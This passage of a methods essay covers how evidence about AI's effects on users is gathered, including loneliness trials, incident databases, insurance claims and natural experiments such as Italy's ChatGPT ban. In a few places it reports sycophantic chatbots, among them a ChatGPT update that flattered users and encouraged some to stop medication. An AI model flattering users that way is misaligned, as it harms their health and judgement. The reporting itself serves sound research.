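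Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of the amount of use, with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Participants who talked about politics for a month ended with better emotional health than people who had talked once, while those who talked about their feelings for a month ended with about the same. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and they say the comparison isn't causal. Neither this research nor the OpenAI and MIT trial can therefore establish how more conversation affects people.

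*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people became less satisfied with their real social lives over three weeks of talking to a flattering chatbot that kept agreeing with them. When participants could pick a style of chatbot, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood. A company that judged its chatbots by how many users chose them would therefore favour the version with the worse effect.

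Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomised whether a chatbot giving relationship advice had information about the user. Participants' sense of closeness to the AI and their view of its usefulness changed over five days, which the researchers attribute more to repeated exposure than to personalisation. But every participant had repeated exposure, so the trial had no comparison group for the effect of that exposure. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a session, leaving 992 participants with five conversations each. People who tired of the AI and stopped partway through would be missing from the results.

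These trials measured different things, but in both Kirk's and Ibrahim's, what people enjoyed in a conversation poorly predicted how they were doing weeks later. Satisfied users who answer surveys are usually reporting on the conversation, so their answers may also be poor evidence of later effects.

### Paying people to stop

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the lottery in the table above, which takes AI away from people who already use it. In the summer of 2026, the study randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

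Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group, roughly enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Participants also saw other people in person more. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked a chatbot for. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in general wellbeing or time spent working.

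This is better evidence that AI can increase loneliness than any survey of people who choose to use it. However, it provides little evidence about AI friends, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore supports the first explanation, but for a kind of use that Gallup's comparison wasn't about.

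Participants also chose whether to stay in the study after the lottery assigned them to groups. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. Money may be the reason, because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for going without AI and the one-day group could earn $5.71. If the people missing from the one-day (control) group were the ones who had become less lonely, the study exaggerates the benefit of stopping.

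To estimate roughly how much this could matter, assume that 86% of the control group would have stayed for the larger bonus. The missing 12 percentage points are then about 14% of the people who should have been in the comparison. To explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have improved by about 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the controls who stayed, which seems unlikely. But the result only narrowly excludes zero (p = 0.028), and a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to make it compatible with no effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

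Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have felt more sociable because they expected to. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. AI may most affect people who would refuse that offer, like the developers who avoided METR's trial.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that heavy use makes people lonely. If it did, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping, but they gained no more than the others. This is only modest evidence, because everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, participants estimated their own time, and a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. People with older accounts did benefit more from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of these users' routines, but early adopters may also differ from later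 ones in other ways.

### When heavy users do better

Comparing people by how much they use chatbots tends to make chatbots look harmful, but the same kind of comparison can make a product look good when its heaviest users were already doing well. Laurence Holt described the best-known case, online mathematics programmes for schools, in *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). Studies had reported impressive gains for pupils who used the software as recommended, but in one large study only about 5% of pupils had done so.

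Suppose a school gives such a programme to 1,000 pupils and 50 of them use it as recommended. These 50 are diligent and would have gained 12 points on a test that year with or without it. The other 950 gain 8. The company can truthfully report that pupils who followed its advice gained 50% more than the rest, even though the software had no effect. Even if the software had caused the 4-point difference, the average benefit across the school would be only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the programme needs to know this average, and could get it from a trial that assigned the programme to whole schools by lottery and counted every pupil, including those who never logged in.

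Comparisons between ways of studying with AI have the same weakness. A student who asks a chatbot for practice questions is probably more motivated than one who asks for a finished essay. When students choose for themselves, those who practise will probably learn more, even if both uses are equally effective for learning.

The evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from users' own accounts and from experiments. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first examined reviews of companion apps, in which many users wrote that the apps had helped. People who felt nothing have less reason to write a review, and De Freitas and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They then ran an experiment, in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, reports a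 less favourable result from a University of British Columbia study, in which students' loneliness fell by about 9% after conversations with peers and by about 2% after conversations with a chatbot. Short-term relief is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings, because a chatbot could comfort someone this evening and also make them less likely to ring a friend over the next fortnight.

Surveys about productivity are even harder to answer accurately, because to say how many hours AI saves, people have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. The developers METR studied were unreliable at this. If people who tried AI and gave up are also less likely to answer, the average reported time saving will be too high.

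Even an accurate count of hours saved may be a poor measure of output. If AI helps a scientist come up with ideas faster but not test them any faster, saving seven hours could produce much less than seven hours' worth of extra science.

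## Incident reports and insurance claims, and who makes them

An incident database starts from the harms. Someone notices that something has gone wrong, connects it with an AI system and tells whoever keeps the list. The length of the list is then:

Reports = users × harms per user × share of harms reported

The number of reports depends on who uses the system and on whose harm people notice and report. If reports double, the system may have become more dangerous, but it may also have twice as many users, or people may have become twice as likely to report. Dividing by the number of users adjusts for growth in use, but it still gives reports per user rather than harms per user.

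### Crashes without miles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named carmakers and robotaxi companies to report crashes in which automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Crashes involving Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise, count only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies whose cars drive themselves must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away and many collisions that only damage property. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

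In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare companies. A few similar crashes can justify an investigation, whatever the mileage.

Even the totals are hard to compare. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for self-driving vehicles and 3,704 for Level 2 systems, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems. Nearly half of the self-driving reports will cover crashes too minor for a Level 2 manufacturer to have to report.

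In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to clean up these reports before they could compare Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The federal data for July 2021 to December 2024 held 1,692 records on highly automated vehicles, but many were duplicates or updates, which left 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as when the arm of a parking gate came down on the car. That left 736 usable incidents. The researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They judged that 22%, or about 160, might have met this standard. Counting the original records would have given about ten times as many crashes.

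The share also differed between companies. It was 35% for Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and 18% to 19% for the others. Cruise may have had worse crashes or reported fewer trivial ones. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo publishes its mileage.

Tesla accounts for 3,763 of the Level 2 crash reports made by July 2026, or about 85%, according to 快科技's *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek. One reason is that Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer without such data may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it.

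Tesla's reports are also rising, with 826 in the first half of 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 in July alone, including four fatal crashes. If the miles driven with the systems on rose by more than 73%, the crash rate fell. Tesla knows the mileage, and Goodall noted in 2024 that Tesla's own safety reports were the only national source of Level 2 crash rates. Outsiders can't use the federal reports to check the rate for each system, because Tesla withholds the software version and they can't tell Autopilot crashes from Full Self-Driving crashes.

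### Harm that makes the news

For AI systems other than cars, the best-known incident lists depend largely on the press. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. The AI Incident Database takes submissions, usually of news events that involve an AI system. In mid-2025 its latest entry was Incident 1075, about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news about AI from around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels entries from the AI Incident Database so that people can sort them by type of risk.

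These lists count events, not people. The New Orleans case is one incident no matter how many faces the software scanned, and a chatbot's harm to a single teenager is also one incident if a newspaper covers it. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of users would not give a meaningful rate.

The lists also favour harms that make good stories. After OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, the model flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. People posted examples, many of them funny, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental-health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but OpenAI took no comparable public action in the following weeks. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the second problem was harder to fix, but they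 suspect it also mattered that the flattery affected nearly everyone and that examples of it spread easily online.

### Equal harm, unequal reporting

Suppose two AI systems have a million users each, and each system harms 2,000 of them. System A helps programmers, who see its mistakes quickly and know where to complain, so they report 20% of the harms. System B helps people apply for welfare benefits. Many of them never find out that the chatbot's mistake caused a refusal, so System B's users report only 2% of the harms. A gets 400 reports and B gets 40, so B looks ten times safer. B could harm nine times as many people and still get fewer reports than A.

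Adjusting for the users' risk can fail too, because the people most at risk may be the least likely to report. Suppose half of B's users read poorly. They suffer 30 harms per 10,000 users and report 1% of them, so they file 0.3 reports per 10,000 users. The other half suffer 10 harms per 10,000 and report 5%, so they file 0.5. A risk score fitted to these reports would be lower for the poor readers, even though they suffer three times as many harms.

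Counting only harms that are hard to miss reduces the bias from unreported incidents. Teoh and colleagues assumed that no fatal crash of a self-driving car had gone unreported, because the press would have covered it. But severe harms are rare, so rates based on them are less precise.

### Reports about one named system

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone who uses a particular system, or is affected by it, could report a bad experience at any time. The organisation running the scheme would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on what it found. For example, a hospital might collect reports about its AI scribe, along with the draft notes and the doctors' corrections. If errors kept appearing in notes from visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital could warn its maternity staff and tell the developer.

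A developer could run an incident reporting scheme for its own product. It would have the most information and could fix problems directly, but it could also ignore the results. An outside group could pressure the developer, but would know little beyond what people reported.

The scheme could also identify groups that report more than their share. One of the proposal's examples is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 2,000 are Black, and 200 report unfair treatment, of whom 80 are Black. The reporting rates are:

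Black applicants: 80 / 2,000 = 4%

Other applicants: 120 / 8,000 = 1.5%

The first rate is 2.7 times the second. If both groups are equally likely to report unfair treatment, and equally likely to be right about it, such treatment is 2.7 times as common among Black applicants. If Black applicants are twice as likely to report it, it is still 1.3 times as common. If they are 2.7 times as likely, there is no difference in treatment. The conclusion therefore requires an assumption about how much the groups' reporting can differ.

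Dai and colleagues suggest that administrators could either make such an assumption or look for other evidence, for instance by verifying some of the reports. Verification shows how many reports are true, but not how many people had something to report and didn't. The calculation also requires the number of applicants in each group, which the bank may not want to share with an outside organization.

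### What drug-safety monitoring can do without a denominator

One model for the proposal is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, through which American health agencies collect reports of medical problems after vaccination. The agencies don't know what share of problems people report, and a report doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the problem. The agencies look for problems that are reported more often than expected and then investigate them.

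After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex.

Drug-safety analysts also use the proportional reporting ratio, which they can calculate without knowing how many patients used a product. It compares the share of one product's reports that mention a problem with the share for other products. If 30 of 1,000 reports about a new vaccine mention myocarditis, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about other vaccines, the ratio is 3% / 0.5% = 6. If publicity made people ten times as likely to report every kind of problem with the new vaccine, 300 of 10,000 reports would mention myocarditis and the ratio would still be 6. But if the publicity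 was about myocarditis, reports of myocarditis would increase more than reports of other problems, and the ratio would go up.

The same measure could show that an unusually large share of complaints about one chatbot concern medical advice, but not that the chatbot is more harmful overall. If a chatbot caused ten times as much of every kind of harm as its competitors, each kind would make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, and every ratio would be 1.

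### Giving a range instead of a guess

An analyst who doesn't know how many harms go unreported can still set limits on the true rate. The economist Charles Manski developed a general way to do this when data are missing. The analyst calculates the answer under the most extreme assumptions that seem possible and reports the whole range. Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using these Manski bounds for AI incident databases in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, and note that the range widens as the unreported share grows.

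In the simplest case, every report is genuine and the number of users is known. If R is the number of reports, N the number of users and ρ the share of harms that go unreported, then:

True rate = R / (N × (1 − ρ))

The analyst calculates this for the lowest and highest plausible values of ρ. For systems A and B, suppose that all the analyst can say is that between 50% and 98% of harms go unreported:

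A: from 400 / 0.5 = 800 harms to 400 / 0.02 = 20,000, or 8 to 200 per 10,000 users

B: from 40 / 0.5 = 80 harms to 40 / 0.02 = 2,000, or 0.8 to 20 per 10,000 users

Both ranges include the true rate of 20, though it is at the top of B's. Because the ranges overlap, the analyst can't tell from the reports which system is more harmful. If the analyst had instead assumed that the unreported share was the same for both, A would have appeared exactly ten times as harmful as B, entirely because of that assumption.

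Collecting more reports would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty comes from unknown reporting rates rather than chance. A survey could narrow them by asking randomly chosen users whether they had been harmed and whether they had reported it. Suppose it showed that people report 10% to 30% of A's harms and 1% to 4% of B's. The ranges would then be 13 to 40 per 10,000 for A and 10 to 40 for B. The analyst still couldn't say which was safer, but A could be at most four times as harmful as B, so the tenfold gap in reports must be misleading. The survey would still miss harms users never noticed.

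Srivastava and Sah ask whether more automated systems cause more harm, but leave the estimates to future work. Their bounds account only for missing reports. They suggest a separate measure, the E-value, for hidden differences between organisations that choose more automation and those that choose less.

### Who buys insurance for AI

Insurance claims are a newer source of evidence about AI. An insurer knows how many customers it covers, and those customers have a financial reason to report their losses. But a liability claim usually starts only after someone else notices the harm, traces it to the customer's AI system and demands compensation. Customers may not report small losses, because they have to pay the first part of any loss themselves.

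The AI insurance market is still young. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began selling cover for AI malfunctions through Lloyd's of London. Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Harms that a policy excludes may not appear in claims data.

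Companies also choose whether to buy cover, and there are reasons to expect the buyers to be either riskier than average (adverse selection) or safer (favourable selection). A company knows more than its insurer about how often its AI fails, and one that expects to be sued has more to gain from a policy. But some risky companies may see little need for one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence is common among the founders of AI companies, which makes them less likely to think insurance is worth the money. A startup with few assets also has less reason to buy cover, because it couldn't pay a huge court award anyway. Insurers may add to favourable selection by turning away companies that don't follow safety practices. The two kinds of selection could roughly cancel out, as with long-term care insurance. These arguments are still mostly theoretical,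 and to test them researchers would need to know about incidents at uninsured companies as well as insured ones.

Trout mainly asks whether insurance would make AI developers safer. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.) Insurance creates moral hazard, but the insurer can also monitor its customers and charge the risky ones more. Suppose that the companies that buy insurance would have had 6 incidents a year per 100 companies if they hadn't bought it. Carelessness adds 2 and the insurer's monitoring prevents 3, so they have 5. Uninsured companies have 8. The insured companies have 3 fewer incidents, but only 1 of the 3 is due to insurance. Claims data wouldn't show even the difference of 3, because uninsured companies don't make claims.

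A fall in claims may not mean a fall in harm. Trout notes that critics of relying on insurers as regulators have found cases where insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information. They have also found insurers charging too little to gain market share, so a low premium is weak evidence of low risk.

Trout recommends requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own. If every major developer had to buy cover, claims would no longer come only from developers that chose to insure. The claims would still provide little statistical evidence, because there are few such developers and catastrophes are rare. Compulsory cover for everyday failures would produce far more claims, but Trout expects it to improve safety less, because companies already risk losing customers when their products fail.

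## Natural experiments when access changes for reasons outside users' control

Users sometimes gain or lose access to AI for reasons outside their control, such as a government banning a chatbot, a server failing, or a company launching a product in one country before another. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes who has access for reasons unrelated to how those people would otherwise have fared. It can partly substitute for random assignment, and nobody has to agree to take part. That is useful for studying AI because some developers refuse to join trials in which they might have to work without AI.

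### Four numbers

Suppose one country bans a chatbot and its neighbour doesn't. The table shows monthly emergency visits for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers.

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Neighbour | 40 | 42 | +2 |

Effect of the ban: −4 − (+2) = −6

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It uses the neighbour's rise to estimate that the first country would have had 52 visits without the ban. Comparing the two countries only after the ban (46 against 42) would make the ban look harmful, because the first country had more visits to begin with. Looking only at the first country would give −4, which ignores the rise in visits next door.

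The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, visits in both countries would have changed by the same amount. The countries can start at very different levels, as long as the difference would have stayed constant. Analysts usually check whether visits in the two countries moved together in the months before the ban. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven, because it concerns what would have happened afterwards without the ban.

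The assumption is least believable when a government acts because of the outcome being studied. If it bans a chatbot after an unusually bad month, visits would probably fall even without the ban. The result can also depend on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. For example, visits might rise from 40 to 60 in the neighbouring country and from 100 to 130 in the country with the ban. If visits would have risen by 20 in both countries without the ban, it caused 10 extra visits, but if they would have risen by 50% in both, it prevented 20.

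### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban late that month. Those concerns were unrelated to how much work Italian programmers were doing, so the ban was a good opportunity to study ChatGPT's effect on their work. Researchers used public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere in Europe.

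*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. The 50% refers to the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation released a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Three broader measures of these programmers' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any of the four measures for other programmers.

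The same researchers replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000 and uses different measures of output. In the new analysis, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

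Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban with 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners had benefited from it most. They argue that a few days is too short a study period because software development cycles through design, coding and testing.

Studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban have produced three different headline findings, two of them from the same researchers. A longer study can pick up slower effects, but it also allows more time for the countries to diverge for other reasons. The large samples help less than they seem to because only one country had the ban. If anything else affected Italian programmers that April, its effect would be counted as ChatGPT's, even with 88,022 records.

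The ban was also easy to get around. Programmers could use a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and searches for such tools rose. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that workarounds made little difference to their results. But their 6.4% is an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If half of them had been using it and all of those users lost access, the loss per user would be about 13%.

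### When somebody else decides who goes first

In a staged release, some people get a product earlier than others, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a staged release at a large American software company in *Generative AI at Work*. The company's customer-support agents answered technical questions by text chat, and an AI assistant suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. Each agent needed a three-hour training session before getting access. Only two people ran the sessions, and the company had a limited budget, so access spread slowly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21.

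Managers, rather than the agents, chose when agents started using the AI assistant. Agents who later got the assistant resolved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Once they had the assistant, they resolved 2.5. Anyone who compared 2.5 with 1.7 would credit the AI with the full difference of 0.8, even though 0.3 of it existed before the agents got the assistant.

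A regression that controlled for month and location, but not for differences between individual agents, estimated a gain of 0.47 problems an hour, or 24%. Comparing each agent with their own earlier work, and controlling for growing experience, reduced the estimate to 0.30, or 15%. More than a third of the first estimate therefore came from who the agents were and how long they had been in the job.

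Comparing agents with themselves over time removes stable differences in skill, but managers might also have picked agents who were improving. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the first person on their team got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The estimated gain rose to 0.55. This counts against the idea that managers' choices had inflated the result, but the size of the gain remains rather uncertain. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the assistant and got similar results.

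Companies can stage a release by country as well. Change.org, a petition website, gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. People with access used the tool for more than half of their petitions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that the tool changed how petitions were written but not how well they did.

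Even a single launch date can be useful, because people often start using AI when their needs are changing. Someone planning a move, for example, may start using ChatGPT and also search Google more than usual. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses that date to study households that were already using ChatGPT anonymously, since they couldn't have chosen the date to suit their plans.

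### An order to double output

An employer's order to use AI may not determine who uses it, so it may be a weaker natural experiment than it sounds. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

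The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. But the order reached everyone on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Developers also still chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters had already been more productive by nearly two standard deviations.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use hadn't changed. If everyone responded to the order by splitting their work into 10% more pull requests, that 10% would cancel out. But if the keenest developers started using AI and working longer hours in the same month, the output from those extra hours would look like an effect of AI. Developers' output had been roughly flat before they adopted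 AI, and longer hours seem to explain at most a fifth of the later gain. Pull requests also got larger, whereas splitting would have made them smaller.

The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only a small part of this is the 12% jump when a developer began using AI. About 70% of the estimate (on the researchers' logarithmic scale) comes from output rising as developers used AI more, and they chose how much to use it. Busy developers would use AI more even if it didn't help them, so He and colleagues treat this part as an association. Methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted give an average gain of 14% to 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

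The comparison group also shrank. After the last of three major model releases, only 36 developers were still working without AI, and people who hold out against such an order are unlikely to be typical. The company could have avoided these problems by randomly choosing which teams got the order and the tools first.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is limited evidence about quality, because the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

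### When companies take a chatbot away

These studies measure how much work people did. The events most relevant to harm occur when a company withdraws a chatbot that people depend on emotionally. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations after the suicide of a 14-year-old user led to legal pressure.

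Several studies have examined how people react to such changes. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* treats the Replika change as a natural experiment. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on Replika's Reddit forum. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 such events and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately after the changes.

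The distress may well be real, and it's a good reason to warn users in advance. But the 30 events weren't a neutral sample, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access completely or there was already evidence that they had reacted badly. They also measured posts rather than people. If 10 of a forum's 1,000 daily posts express distress, and 10 unhappy people who normally only read the forum each add a distressed post about the change, the share of distressed posts nearly doubles without anyone becoming unhappier.

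More importantly, these studies measure the effect of losing a chatbot, not whether using it had been harming people. Someone who quits smoking may feel terrible for two weeks, but that isn't evidence that smoking was good for them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who experienced age limits as the loss of something that helped them cope. They could feel that loss whether the chatbot had been helping them or had made them dependent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and noted a lack of systematic studies.

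Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI. Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, the group that had stopped for 14 days was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and few of them had been using AI for companionship.

The Character.AI limit could support a better study of harm. Researchers could compare the change in emergency visits among 17-year-olds with the change among 18-year-olds, who kept their access. This comparison would work only if the limit reduced use, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that signing up with a false age is easy.

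OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 is less promising. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the replacement as a natural experiment on emotional attachment, but ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), so access again depended on whether users chose to pay.

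New laws may offer another opportunity. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes bills signed in September that include limits on chatbot sessions. Researchers could compare teenagers in California with those in other states. But if the chatbot and social media rules take effect together, the comparison won't show which caused any difference, and if companies apply the limits nationwide, there will be no unaffected group to compare with.

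### Offering access at random

Researchers don't have to wait for a ban. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose some people to receive an offer or a reminder, and everyone remains free to use the product or not. The randomness makes the two groups alike, and the offer makes one of them use the product more. The effect of use is then:

Effect = difference in outcomes / difference in use

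Imagine that a company offers a free chatbot subscription to a random half of a large group. People are of three kinds, though nobody can tell in advance who is which:

| Kind of person | Share | Harms per 1,000 without the offer | Harms per 1,000 with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the chatbot anyway | 30% | 40 | 40 |
| Uses it only if offered | 20% | 15 | 20 |
| Never uses it | 50% | 10 | 10 |

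Without the offer, the overall rate is 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 harms per 1,000. With it, the rate is 21. Use rises from 30% to 50%, so the estimated effect is:

(21 − 20) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 5 extra harms per 1,000 users

This is correct for the people in the middle row, whose rate rises from 15 to 20. Comparing users with non-users in the half without the offer would have given 40 against 11, a gap of 29.

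The 5 applies only to people whose decision to use the chatbot depends on the offer. The keenest users have 40 harms per 1,000 with or without the offer, and the experiment can't show whether the chatbot causes all of those harms or prevents even more. It also can't show how the chatbot would affect people who would refuse any offer. The cost-curve test in health insurance has the same limitation, because it covers only employees whose choice of plan depends on the price. If the greatest worry is about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day, an experiment whose offer attracts occasional users won't address it.

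The division is also valid only if the offer affects outcomes solely by changing people's use, and doesn't discourage anyone from using the AI. Suppose the email with the offer also lists a crisis helpline, which prevents 0.5 harms per 1,000 people. The difference in outcomes falls from 1 to 0.5, and the estimated effect falls from 5 to 2.5. Because the offer changes only a fifth of people's behaviour, dividing by 0.2 multiplies every error by five, including errors due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 21 harms per 1,000, the company would need more than 300,000 people in each half. A large AI company could run a study of that size if it were able to track the participants' outcomes.

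The same division gives the Illinois wellness programme's effect on staff departures among participants (−1.2 / 0.56 = −2.1 percentage points). Nobody in that trial's control group could join, so every participant joined because of the offer, and the estimate included the people keenest to take part.

When a trial gives people access to an AI tool, they often still choose how much to use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in which customer-service agents with access to an AI assistant worked faster and got higher ratings. The agents decided when to use the assistant, so the experiment shows the effect of access but not how much use would be best.

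An outage reduces use among people who didn't choose to stop. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses ChatGPT outages to study how relying on it affects students' grades. Students who take longer over a question are more likely to run into an outage, so the researchers adjusted for the time taken. But an outage might also slow students down, in which case the adjustment could remove part of the effect. Outages are also too short to reveal harms that build up over months.

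### Outcomes that the product can't affect

When users' access hasn't changed for reasons outside their control, researchers can still look for signs that users and non-users were different to begin with. One way is to compare them on a negative control outcome, which is something the product can't affect. In the classic example, older people who have had the flu vaccine are less likely to die even before the flu season starts, when there is hardly any flu to protect them from. The vaccinated must therefore have been healthier already, and this must also explain part of their apparent protection during the season. The Hungarian COVID-19 data from outside the epidemic revealed bias in the same way.

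For a companion chatbot, researchers might compare how often teenage users and non-users are injured as car passengers. Suppose users have 40% more emergency visits for self-harm than non-users, and also 30% more passenger injuries. A chatbot is unlikely to cause car crashes, so the users probably have harder lives in some way, perhaps with less money or less careful parents. Researchers should not subtract 30 from 40 and attribute the other 10 points to the chatbot, because those circumstances may affect self-harm more or less than they affect passenger injuries.

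A negative control outcome has to depend on the hidden differences that worry the researcher. Appendicitis would be a poor choice here because it has little to do with a teenager's home life, so users and non-users would probably have similar rates of it even if their homes were very different.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, apply the idea to simulated users. Developers sometimes test a chatbot by having a language model play a person, such as a 30-year-old man, instead of recruiting real people. The method's apparent advantage over a randomised trial is that the same invented person can meet both versions of the chatbot. But the model fills in whatever the description leaves out, so that person may change between versions. If one health coach uses technical language, the model may play a serious athlete, and with a simpler coach it may play someone who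 rarely exercises. The two coaches then have different users, as they might if real people had chosen between them.

To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about traits that a conversation shouldn't change, such as race, citizenship and political party. In one test, a chatbot discussed a book either favourably or unfavourably before the questions. They measured how much the answers differed between the two conditions by adding up the gaps in each answer's percentage and halving the total. For example, if the simulated users are 50% Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20% independents in one condition, and 40%, 45% and 15% in the other, the difference is (10 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 15 percentage points. At least 15% of the users in one condition would have to change party for the groups to match.

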